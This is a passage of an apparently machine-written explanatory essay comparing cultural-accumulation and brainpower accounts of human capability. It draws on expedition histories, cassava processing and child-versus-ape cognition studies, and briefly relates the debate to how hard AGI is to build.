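# Cultural accumulation versus individual brainpower as the source of human capability

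## Two explanations of why humans dominate the planet

Humans live on every continent and build technology that no other species approaches. Anthropologists, psychologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about why. On the *cultural account*, human capability comes mainly from knowledge that people learn from one another and improve across generations. On the *brainpower account*, it comes mainly from individual brains' ability to reason and learn. Most participants in the debate think both matter but disagree about which matters more. The answer also affects how hard we should expect it to be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

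The lines leading to humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, and the two genomes differ at little more than 1% of the DNA letters that biologists can align. Yet wild chimpanzees still live only in equatorial Africa, while humans have spread across the world. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, date the human departure from Africa to between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. People reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and nearly the southern tip of South America by 13,000. They had set out as tropical foragers, but on the steppe of northern Eurasia, where temperatures fell to −20 °C for months at a time, they needed fitted clothing, solid shelters and a way to make heat and light without trees.

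Local genetic change explains only a small part of how humans live in such different environments. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, point out that the same kind of brain is found in three foraging peoples, the !Kung in the Kalahari, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay. That brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the obvious explanation is that people were clever enough to work out how to live in each new place. Defenders of the cultural account doubt that anyone is clever enough to do this.

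### Copying, improving and copying again

Their case depends on distinguishing two ways of learning. *Social learning* is learning from other individuals or from what they produce, by watching, copying, reading or taking lessons. *Individual learning*, which much of the literature calls asocial learning, is learning by one's own trial, observation or reasoning. Real cases usually mix the two, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) points out. For example, an apprentice watches the master and then practises alone.

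The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson supplied much of the mathematics for the cultural explanation in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. They treated culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes and modelled how a technique or belief spreads through a population. *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel* (Mesoudi, 2017) lists several parts of this process that have no counterpart in genetics: people deliberately alter what they have learned, tend to do what most others do, and copy successful or prestigious individuals. The models also showed that natural selection favours sticking with what one has copied chiefly when learning alone takes a lot of effort or is error-prone, and when the environment changes, but not too fast.

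Cultural accumulation starts with faithful copying. Boyd and Richerson imagine an early human who learns, in lucky circumstances, to strike useful flakes from a stone. Companions who only spend time near the same stones may also discover the technique, but each starts from scratch, and any refinement is lost when the person who found it dies. Companions who can watch and reproduce the technique also acquire the refinements. Researchers call this *imitation*, social learning that copies the actions as well as their result.

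Occasional improvement comes next, which Boyd and colleagues illustrate with a hunting bow. A hunter who copies an elder's bow already has a weapon that works. About half of all small random changes to a decent design improve it slightly, whereas a large random change helps only if it happens to point toward a much better design. Without social learning, the hunter's improvements would disappear when he died, but in a species that copies, his grandchildren can start from the improved bow. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation made bows 1% better and lost nothing in copying. After 100 generations, bows would be about 2.7 times as good (1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7) without any generation having made a large improvement.

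Selective copying speeds this up, even when the copier doesn't know which features matter. A young man sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. It is thicker, it tapers less, and the sinew on its back has a different plait. He copies all three features, though only the plait makes the difference. Copying the useless features adds some noise, but the plait will spread as long as bows that have it tend to shoot farther. Another hunter might copy the shape of his bow from the best bowyer in camp and the plait from the best hunter in the next camp, and end up with a better bow than anyone had before, without anyone inventing anything.

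Over enough generations the result is *cumulative culture*, socially transmitted knowledge improved until no individual could have worked it out alone. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, credits the term to the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who introduced it in 1993 to explain why human traditions grow more complex over time while those of other animals do not appear to. The standard comparison is with a ratchet, a wheel that turns only forward, because copying preserves each improvement until someone adds the next. To show how quickly improvements can accumulate, Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, cites the 66 years between the Wright brothers' first powered flight and the Moon landing.

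The condition that no individual could have done it alone is hard to test. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, trace it to Boyd and Richerson's 1996 paper and complain that experimenters seldom check it properly. A typical check gives a lone person and a chain of people, each building on the last one's work, the same total time on a task. If the chain does better, that may show only that people improve faster in a group, and the lone person might have done as well with more time.

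Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who worked with Boyd, brought the cultural account to a wide readership in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He and Michael Muthukrishna also added the idea of the *collective brain*, a population whose members learn from one another and so innovate as a group. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) states the idea most strongly, claiming that an innovation no more needs a particular innovator than a thought needs a particular neuron. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) support the idea with the history of multiple invention. Calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each came from more than one person at about the same time, which suggests that the ideas they combined were already in circulation. But very few of the people who had access to the ideas behind calculus put them together, so individual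 ability may also have mattered.

### Reasoning, language and cooperation

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that a species that can reason about cause and effect has an advantage over the organisms it eats. Nearly everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is a body part that another organism benefits from keeping. So prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve countermeasures, all over many generations. Members of a species that reasons this way can invent a trap, or a way to soak the toxins out of a root, within a single lifetime, while the organisms they eat can respond only by evolving. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore had named this way of living the "cognitive niche" in 1987. In Pinker's version, the reasoning rests on "intuitive theories", built-in expectations about how objects, living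 things and other minds behave.

Language lets people trade know-how for later favours. Know-how is excellent for this because someone who explains how to fish keeps the skill, unlike someone who gives away a fish. The explanation takes only seconds and may be worth a great deal to the listener. But talk is pointless among people who would only use the information against each other. Pinker concludes that causal reasoning, language and cooperation among non-relatives evolved together, each making the others more valuable, in a lineage that already had free hands, ate meat and lived in groups.

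Pinker's best illustration is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, as described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance. They smoke it with crusts from old termite nests, which burn slowly and very hot, and plug the other exits where smoke comes out. Once, after the men had dug several holes and found nothing, one of them knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard the knot and found the animal at once. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of this reasoning from earlier generations and improvised some of it.

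On this view, distinct cultures result from the kind of mind people have. Humans depend on learned information and move around often, so when a group splits, the know-how and customs of the two halves diverge. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution, beyond what people ordinarily call history, a primary role in explaining how human mental faculties evolved.

He also explains how minds shaped by foraging can do physics. People reuse their understanding of space and force to think about abstract matters, as when they say that a light "went" from green to red. Pinker acknowledges that modern science does not come naturally, and that people had to extend their faculties this way over history and in their own schooling. He thereby grants culture a large role in modern achievements, though he does not present this as a concession.

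### What the two sides disagree about

Boyd and colleagues answered Pinker in 2011. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. Some of their evidence concerns European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. These cases are strong evidence against the view that intelligence alone explains our success, but weaker evidence against Pinker's account, because the hunters he describes also talk, cooperate and inherit a good part of what they know.

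In the cognitive-niche view, social learning saves effort because one person works something out and everyone else copies it. Boyd and colleagues raise a deeper objection to this view, pointing to evolutionary models in which copying that only saves effort leaves a population no better adapted than before. In these models, copying improves adaptation only if it also helps the population find better solutions.

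The central question is therefore where good solutions come from. If Pinker is right, somebody usually understood why a tool works, and others could learn that along with the tool. If Boyd and colleagues are right, populations often keep and combine whatever happens to work, and end up with practices that none of their users fully understands. Boyd and colleagues' example from Fiji fits the second description. Food taboos there steer pregnant and nursing women away from marine species that carry dangerous toxins. The women share the taboos but give different reasons for them, and they tend to learn the taboos from women of high standing. This is good evidence that a practice can persist without a shared explanation, but weaker evidence about how the taboos began, since someone long ago may have noticed who fell ill and drawn the right conclusion.

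When the origin of a technology is recorded, it can be messy. Inuit hunters in West Greenland could not use guns from their kayaks because the boat veered off course when they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, modeled on a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because of his reputation. They made the plates badly and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates worked there, and fifty years of small changes turned them into the modern keel. Boyd and colleagues present this as a case of cultural evolution, and the decisive step was indeed an accident. But Reimer was trying to solve a specific problem and borrowed a solution by analogy, as Pinker would expect.

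The two sides also differ over which abilities natural selection favoured. Pinker argues that it favoured reasoning, language and sociability together, while Boyd and colleagues emphasise the ability to learn from others above all. In their view, larger brains were useful because there was so much valuable culture to acquire and store. They argue that cleverness rises by degrees from opossums to monkeys to apes, whereas humans far exceed every other species in both social learning and geographic range. But humans also stand apart in grammatical language and cooperation with non-relatives, and the effects of these traits cannot be separated statistically when only one species has them. Pinker proposes to look for traces of selection in genes that affect intelligence, language and social behaviour. Finding them would refute a purely cultural explanation, but not the account of Boyd and colleagues,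 in which selection also reshaped the brain.

Part of the disagreement between the two papers comes from their addressing different questions. Pinker mainly wants to explain how human mental faculties arose, while Boyd and colleagues want to explain how humans came to thrive in so many habitats. One could accept much of Pinker's explanation and still think that humans thrive in so many habitats mainly because of culture. The cultural account has also always included intelligence. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), individual intelligence already had a key role in the 1985 book, in which fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, achieves more than any single genius. In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) think the field has since neglected this role and needs to study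 innovation and flexible thinking as seriously as copying. Derex considers it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or is only sped up by it.

### How the dispute reaches AI

A *language model* is a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, developers gather a very large body of mostly human text and cut it into *tokens*, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting text well requires some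 grasp of what the text is about, so the model picks up facts and methods along with grammar.

*Reinforcement learning* usually follows pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that checks the final answer, or a second model that imitates human ratings. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can find methods that weren't in its training text. Pretraining resembles social learning, because the model learns from what people have produced, while reinforcement learning resembles individual learning. The comparison is loose, because reinforcement learning that uses human ratings also passes on human preferences.

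Researchers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per adjustable number per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers that reads 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP.

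The dispute over human origins bears on how hard AGI is to build, because it concerns whether evolution mainly had to produce a good imitator. If apes already had most of the necessary machinery and chiefly lacked the ability to copy well, the step to humans may have been fairly small, and a machine that learns well from others may be most of the way to AGI. If reasoning, language and cooperation had to develop together over millions of years, AGI will require more than a machine that learns well from others.

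The other question is whether a machine can skip the long process of cultural accumulation. People needed thousands of years to develop written numerals, algebra and the controlled experiment, and a language model is trained on text that contains all of them. If the model acquires these tools from the text, forecasters who estimate the FLOP needed for AGI from animal evolution, or from one human childhood, have to decide how much of that computation the text makes unnecessary. If text mostly records the results of thinking, and the ability to get new results stayed in the writers' brains, developers must produce that ability by other means, such as reinforcement learning, which requires more computation.

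## Stranded explorers and what one person can work out alone

If human success depends on learning from others, intelligent adults should do badly in an unfamiliar place when nobody teaches them how to live there. Defenders of the cultural account look for evidence in expeditions that went wrong. The best documented is the Victorian Exploring Expedition, which left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, was a police superintendent who had never explored before. William John Wills navigated. Phoenix (2017) reconstructed the journey in *More like a picnic party*, using the surviving records and walking the route himself.

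### To the Gulf and back

The expedition started with 25 men, 70 animals, six wagons and about 21 tonnes of stores. Burke split the party at Menindee on the Darling River and again at Cooper Creek, a string of waterholes in the dry interior. On 16 December he left the creek for the Gulf of Carpentaria, on the north coast, with Wills, Charles Gray and a camel handler named John King. They took six camels, a horse and twelve weeks' food. King testified that the animals could have carried more (Burke & Wills Web, *Minutes of Evidence*). William Brahe stayed at the creek with three men and orders to wait three months.

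The four men reached tidal water in February 1861, having eaten 73% of their provisions on the first 45% of the journey. On the way back, heavy rain at first held them to four or five miles a day. For a month each man lived on a quarter of a pound of flour a day, ten sticks of dried meat and whatever portulaca, a leafy wild plant, he could pick. King had seen plenty of kangaroos, emus and turkeys on the way north, but the party was in a hurry and seldom hunted. Gray died on 17 April. The others spent that day burying him, and reached the depot on the evening of 21 April to find that Brahe had left earlier that day.

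Brahe had buried about 99 kilograms of food. Wills and King wanted to follow their old track towards the Darling, but Burke decided to make for Mount Hopeless in South Australia, where he expected to find a cattle station within 150 miles. The men reburied the box with a note inside and left the mark on the tree as it was. When Brahe came back on 8 May to check, he saw no sign of them and rode away after about fifteen minutes. By then one of the two remaining camels was dead and the other was dying. On foot the men couldn't carry enough water to cross the desert, and in late May they turned back about 45 miles from the creek.

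### Living on nardoo

The Yandruwandha, the Aboriginal people of that part of Cooper Creek, gave the explorers food soon after they left the depot. In *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide*, Wills recorded gifts of fish, baked rats and a bread called nardoo. On 2 May the explorers repaid one of these gifts with sugar and fish-hooks.

Nardoo comes from a small fern that grows where the ground floods. When the plant dies back, it leaves hard black cases full of spores. Yandruwandha women swept these up with grass brooms, cleaned them and pounded them between stones. They mixed the flour with water and baked it as cakes or served it as a thin porridge. The explorers had eaten the bread but didn't know where it came from. When Burke and Wills tried to ask how the plant grew, their hosts gave them more bread. On 10 May Wills went looking for a nardoo tree. Phoenix points out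 that preparing nardoo was women's work, so the Yandruwandha would have fed male guests without showing them how to prepare it.

King spotted the spore cases on 17 May, and Wills wrote that the men now felt able to support themselves on the creek. But gathering was slow, probably because they picked up the cases one by one. At first they had no grindstone and had to boil the cases, but they later found a pounding stone in a deserted camp. By 20 June they were living on nardoo alone, and Wills put their supply at four to five pounds a day for three men, or 600 to 750 grams each. Phoenix cites a chemist's 1985 analysis of a small sample, which found 128 kilocalories per 100 grams. At that rate each man was getting roughly 770 to 960 kilocalories a day while gathering, carrying and pounding in the cold. The same analysis implies that each needed about 2.2 kilograms a day.

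Burke had meanwhile damaged relations with the people who could have fed them. *Narrative of John King* describes a man running off with an oilcloth and Burke firing over his head. That night a large group arrived with cooked fish, and Burke knocked the nets out of their hands. According to King, Burke feared the visitors would always be at the camp if he became too friendly. Phoenix counts five earlier occasions on which Burke readily accepted food, although popular retellings have him refusing help throughout. Gifts of food reached him on only seven of the 71 days after the return to the depot. Wills got on much better with the Yandruwandha and tried to live with them, but they signalled to him to leave and moved camp in early June.

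By late June Wills could not stand. He urged Burke and King to look for the Yandruwandha, and they left him with eight days' supply of pounded nardoo. Burke died within days, and King returned to find Wills dead as well.

King then followed footprints to a Yandruwandha camp. He shot crows for his hosts and treated a woman's sore arm, and she and her husband began giving him nardoo every morning and evening. When the group tried to send him away, he pretended not to understand and followed them. He was thin and weak when a relief party found him on 15 September, but he told its surveyor, Edwin Welch, that he had been getting stronger. King lived because people who knew the place fed and sheltered him. He hadn't mastered their way of life, so his survival is evidence for the value of cooperation and exchange at least as much as for cultural learning.

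### Did the explorers poison themselves?

Many accounts say the men died because they skipped a step in preparing nardoo. The plant contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). A shortage of thiamine causes beriberi, which weakens the legs and can damage the heart. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* attributes the deaths to malnutrition hastened by beriberi, and credits the Yandruwandha with a careful method that removed the enzyme. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* names soaking as the step the men missed. The native plant society ANPSA also thinks plenty of water washes out or dilutes the enzyme.

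Phoenix traces the story to two contradictory theories. In 1982 a researcher named Bergin argued that the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by baking it, while the explorers ate it as raw porridge. In 1994 the biochemists John Earl and Barry McCleary argued that the enzyme withstands heat, that the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe with water, and that the explorers went wrong by baking it. The historical evidence fits neither theory, because the Yandruwandha ate nardoo both baked and with water, and gave it to the explorers both ways. Alfred Howitt, who led the relief party, saw Yandruwandha women bake it into cakes. Benny Kerwin, whom Phoenix calls the last Yandruwandha speaker, described people eating it with water from a mussel shell.

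The enzyme may still have made things worse, because the men ate little besides nardoo in their last weeks, while the Yandruwandha also had fish and other foods. But King complained of severe pains in his legs and back on the return from the Gulf, before he had tasted nardoo. Wills's slow pulse and clear mind also fit poorly with beriberi as the only cause. Too little food, exhaustion and cold explain much of what happened without any mistake in preparing the nardoo. Even so, the men lacked important local knowledge, such as where nardoo grew, how to gather it quickly and how to catch enough fish to go with it.

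### Franklin in the Arctic and Strain in Panama

Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 with 128 men and two well-equipped ships to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all the men died. *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes, 2016), a magazine article named after Henrich's book, contrasts them with the Inuit, who lived in the same region and called a nearby bay Uqsuqtuuq, meaning "lots of fat". The Inuit could hunt seals, find fresh water, build snow houses and heat them with seal-oil lamps. Franklin's crews didn't learn enough of this in three years to save themselves.

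This is a better test than Cooper Creek in one respect, because the crews had years instead of weeks. But historians still argue over how much scurvy, other disease and perhaps lead from tinned food had weakened them. Local game may also have been too scarce for so many men in one place, however well they hunted.

Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men into the Darien forest of Panama in 1854 to look for a canal route, ignoring the advice of the Cuna who lived there. His men had frontier experience, but their fishhook broke, and their attempts to make hooks, spears, fish traps and canoes failed. They fired guns to signal between groups, but nobody heard the shots, whereas the Cuna used drums, whose low notes travel farther through trees. The men repeatedly got sick from eating poisonous plants and animals, including a toad. Most lived on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth. Six died before a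 British party with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the others.

Defenders of the cultural account find Strain's case especially telling because monkeys live well in that forest, which shows that a primate can find food there. His men had large brains and language, and cooperated well, but could not do what the Cuna did every day. But twenty-one of them stayed alive on food they found themselves.

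### Why nobody notices a missing step in cassava

Bitter cassava, also called manioc, is a better example than nardoo of a recipe whose purpose is hard to see. Its starchy root is a staple food in the Amazon but contains dangerous amounts of cyanide when raw. In the procedure Holmes describes, people scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then leave them to stand for two days before eating.

The plant stores its cyanide bound to a sugar. Grating breaks the cells and brings this compound into contact with an enzyme that frees the cyanide. Soaking, standing and heating then remove the freed cyanide. Boiling a whole root destroys the enzyme too early, so much of the bound cyanide stays in the food.

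Suppose a sensible cook wants to know which steps matter. She only rinses the root, finds it less bitter and serves it. Nobody falls ill that evening and she has saved two days, so she concludes that the steps she skipped are unnecessary. But those steps protect her family from harm that may take months or years to show, such as goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck. By then, there are many other possible causes of the illness. Watching the neighbours won't help either, because where everyone follows the full recipe, hardly anyone has seen a case of poisoning.

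In the podcast interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Patel asked Henrich how anyone could discover such a procedure without understanding it. Henrich thinks people began by responding sensibly to a bitter taste. In his account, households that processed the root more thoroughly then stayed healthier and had more children, and others copied them in many things, including recipes. Small benefits might take a thousand years to spread this way. The process is plausible, and Henrich sees a similar lack of understanding among Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, but nobody recorded how the cassava recipe began. As with the Fijian food taboos, someone may have reasoned out part of it.

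Henrich's evidence that the full recipe is hard to rediscover comes from Africa, where European traders introduced cassava from South America. In a spoken remark, without figures or dates, he says that people there at once began eating badly processed cassava and developing goitre. Many African communities do soak or ferment the roots effectively. Outbreaks of konzo, a paralysis of the legs linked to cassava cyanide, have tended to occur during drought or war, when hungry people cut short methods they already knew. The African evidence therefore supports Henrich's point that people can eat a dangerous food for a long time without noticing the danger, but ignorance doesn't explain some of the later poisoning.

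### What the failures can show

According to the cultural account, inherited local knowledge must explain why the newcomers and the local people fared differently, because both had the same kind of brain and the newcomers had every reason to try hard. At Cooper Creek, though, the two groups also differed in other ways. King testified that he, Burke and Wills had been extremely weak for about ten days before they reached the depot. They arrived hours too late, chose a bad route and failed to change the mark on the tree. Burke, their leader, drove off people who were bringing food.

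They were also adults trained in another culture. That culture gave them guns and a way to navigate across a continent, but it also encouraged Burke to think of the Yandruwandha as a nuisance. Explorers like these show at most how well people trained for one way of life can switch to another, not what a mind without culture would do. Some colonists claimed that no experienced bushman would have starved on Cooper Creek, and Welch agreed, adding that King was no bushman. Phoenix warns against the related idea that the creek was a land of plenty. Even in a good season, the Yandruwandha relied on nardoo, a poor food that took a lot of work.

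Writers choose these expeditions because they ended in disaster, so the cases don't show how often stranded people fail. Some people coped. In the same expedition, a police trooper named Lyons and a saddler named Macpherson lost most of their horses in the desert and lived on nardoo cakes while Dick, their Aboriginal guide, walked back to the Darling for help. The best-known castaway is Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor who spent more than four years alone on an island off Chile, from 1704 to 1709. When his gunpowder ran out, he chased down goats on foot, and he made clothes from their skins. But the climate was mild, he had brought a knife and a hatchet, and earlier sailors had left the goats there and sown turnips. Selkirk's case suggests that a resourceful person can improvise a living in an easy environment where some of what he already knows still applies.

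The disasters are good evidence for a modest version of the cultural account, which is that one person or a small party cannot quickly reinvent the knowledge needed to live in a difficult place. Delay and poor leadership weaken each case, but the same difficulty appears in a desert, on sea ice and in a rainforest. Stranded people did work out some things. Wills boiled wild beans and found them good, and he got a fresh fish by checking what a flock of crows was quarrelling over, but these discoveries fell far short of a full diet.

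None of the expeditions tests whether a group would still fail after centuries. Franklin's crews had three years and no children to carry on what they learned. The ancestors of the Inuit and the Yandruwandha were newcomers too, and they or their descendants worked out how to live in these places. The cultural account requires that groups can do this, given time. Cassava in Africa comes closest to a test over centuries, and the result was mixed. Populations can also lose skills they once had, as the Tasmanians are said to have done, but that is more about keeping knowledge than rediscovering it.

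The explorers' failures don't support the boldest claim, that individual reasoning contributes little to human capability. They would be just as likely if reasoning had produced everything the local people knew. Suppose every useful technique on Cooper Creek came from someone's deliberate thought, and an able adult makes one such discovery in thirty years. A community of 100 adults who share what they find will make about 100 discoveries in that time, while three stranded men with ten weeks have about one chance in fifty of making even one. A newcomer would therefore be equally helpless whether Pinker or Boyd and colleagues are right. Deciding between their accounts would take evidence of how people first arrived at the seal-oil lamp or the cassava recipe, and for most old techniques no such record exists.

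## Children, apes and bumblebees given the same kinds of test

Burke's party and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain, so their story can't show how much the brain itself contributes, but comparisons between species might. If each human reasons and remembers better than an ape, a young child should beat an ape at nearly every task. If the human advantage lies in learning from others, the child should stand out mainly at watching, copying and communicating, and do no better than the ape on tasks with sticks and cups.

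Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, made this comparison on a large scale, testing 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten dealt with the physical world, such as tracking a reward as the experimenter moved it, picking the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six dealt with other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. In the social learning task, the experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, then let the participant try.

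| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

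The children scored about the same as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and understanding what they think. In their view, children use these early skills to acquire most of the other abilities that set adults apart from apes.

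The averages depend heavily on a few trials, though. Each overall score is the mean of three scales, and the social learning scale had only three trials per participant. That scale alone accounts for about two thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees. The tie in physical scores is due in large part to a single trial with a stick, in which 74% of the chimpanzees and 23% of the children got the reward. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, where they had to make a judgement before acting. For instance, when a noise revealed the reward's location, they scored 85% and the chimpanzees 61%. Without the stick trial, the physical averages would be about 73% for the children and 67% for the chimpanzees.

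Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern and offered another explanation. Perhaps humans are better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Pinker's account, which centres on causal reasoning.

### What a tie at two and a half can show

Children get better at physical tasks as they grow, so they are bound to match chimpanzees at some age. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose to test children at an age when they were about level with chimpanzees in physical skill. The tie on the physical tasks is therefore unsurprising. The size of the children's lead on the social tasks is more informative, because a uniform human advantage would have shown up equally in both halves of the test battery.

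Older children pull ahead on physical tasks too, and both accounts can explain it. On the cultural account, they have had more years to learn counting words, tools and explanations from adults. On the brainpower account, a toddler's brain is still far from fully grown, whereas the average chimpanzee in the study was ten years old. Separating these explanations would require children who grow up without culture, and no ethical experiment can provide them.

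The toddlers had already lived for more than two years among people who showed them things, and they had been talking for about a year. The apes had human carers but were not raised as children are. So we can't tell from the scores whether children are born better at copying or learn to copy well.

Humans also designed and ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies with these social tasks had found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. They also found that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects. Nervousness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but chimpanzees might still learn more from watching another chimpanzee than a human.

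Results from other species raise a different doubt. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and got largely comparable results. In 2020, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported similar results for ravens. These animals may in fact be about equally good at the tasks, but if the battery barely separates a baboon or a raven from a chimpanzee, a tie between a chimpanzee and a child is weak evidence that the two reason equally well.

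The contrast between social skill and general intelligence may also be too sharp. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, where the wild animals are sociable, with those from Borneo, where they are more solitary. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves better individual learning. If so, a long history of culture would have produced some of human brainpower.

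### A puzzle box with three stages

The battery tested participants one at a time, but culture happens in groups. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a box that could be solved in three stages. Sliding a door released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to release a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to release the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got increasingly large and attractive stickers.

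Each of four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had the box for 30 hours. One chimpanzee reached the last stage and four more reached the middle one. In four other groups, the researchers trained a female to work the whole box in front of her companions, but this didn't help them much. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the middle stage and none had reached the last. The 35 children, aged three and four, had only two and a half hours per group, but 15 of them reached the last stage.

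The children treated the box as a shared task. The researchers counted 23 times when one child taught another, always in words ("push that button there") and sometimes also with a gesture. Children gave away 215 stickers they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin gave food to another, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their young more often than the young took it from them. The children were also much more likely than the animals to repeat what they had just seen someone else do.

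Within the groups, children who got more of this help went further. Of the 15 who reached the last stage, nine had received teaching, 11 had received stickers and 11 had mostly copied the moves they saw. All 15 had at least one of these advantages. Of the eight who never opened the first door, seven had none. Dean and colleagues also considered other explanations, such as that dominant animals hog the box or that theft removes the reason to try, and found little support for them. They concluded that cumulative culture needs teaching, imitation and generosity together.

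The results for scrounging, one of the rejected explanations, are a reason to be careful with the others. Children who lost more stickers to scroungers also reached higher stages, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.60 for teaching, 0.54 for gifts and 0.41 for copying. Presumably the successful children lost more because they had more to steal. Dean and colleagues consider it improbable that success brought on the teaching and the gifts, or that some third factor produced both the help and the success. But a keen child who stays at the box will hear more advice, pick up more gifts and have more time to find the dial, which could explain at least part of the correlation.

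Two of the original researchers later joined a team that checked this directly by giving the box to children one at a time. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, tested 35 children of about the same age for 20 minutes each and found that children can reach the last stage without help.

The original experiment therefore can't show that children need help to solve the box, though help may well speed them up. If a four-year-old alone can do in 20 minutes what one chimpanzee in 33 managed in 30 hours, the difference between the species can't lie entirely in how they treat one another. Some of it must come from what each child already has, which could be better reasoning, as the brainpower account holds, or a few years' experience with buttons and dials at home.

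Reindl and colleagues also note that some researchers call any tradition cumulative if it improves as it passes from one individual to another, even if one individual could have invented the result. The puzzle box results meet this looser definition but not the stricter one, which requires a result that no individual could have invented alone. Small children may not yet meet the stricter definition in any task, and at this age they receive cumulative culture more than they add to it. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* (Reindl and Tennie, 2018), chains of children built towers, and each child could learn from earlier builders, but the towers did not improve beyond what children could build alone.

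Apes may also have trouble with improvement because they stick to what works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a token out of a box and then watched a companion use a quicker one. Only a few switched. Most switched once the experimenters made the old method much less efficient. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, tried something similar with 167 children aged three to five. Most switched, though many later went back to the worse method. Dean and colleagues had seen no such conservatism in their chimpanzees, who kept fiddling with the box after solving the first stage, perhaps because trying more things is easier than giving up a method that still works.

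### Remembering numbers at a glance

Defenders of the cultural account often cite a chimpanzee named Ayumu, because he seemed to beat university students at a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007) taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In a harder version, five numerals appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. Guessing would succeed once in 120 tries.

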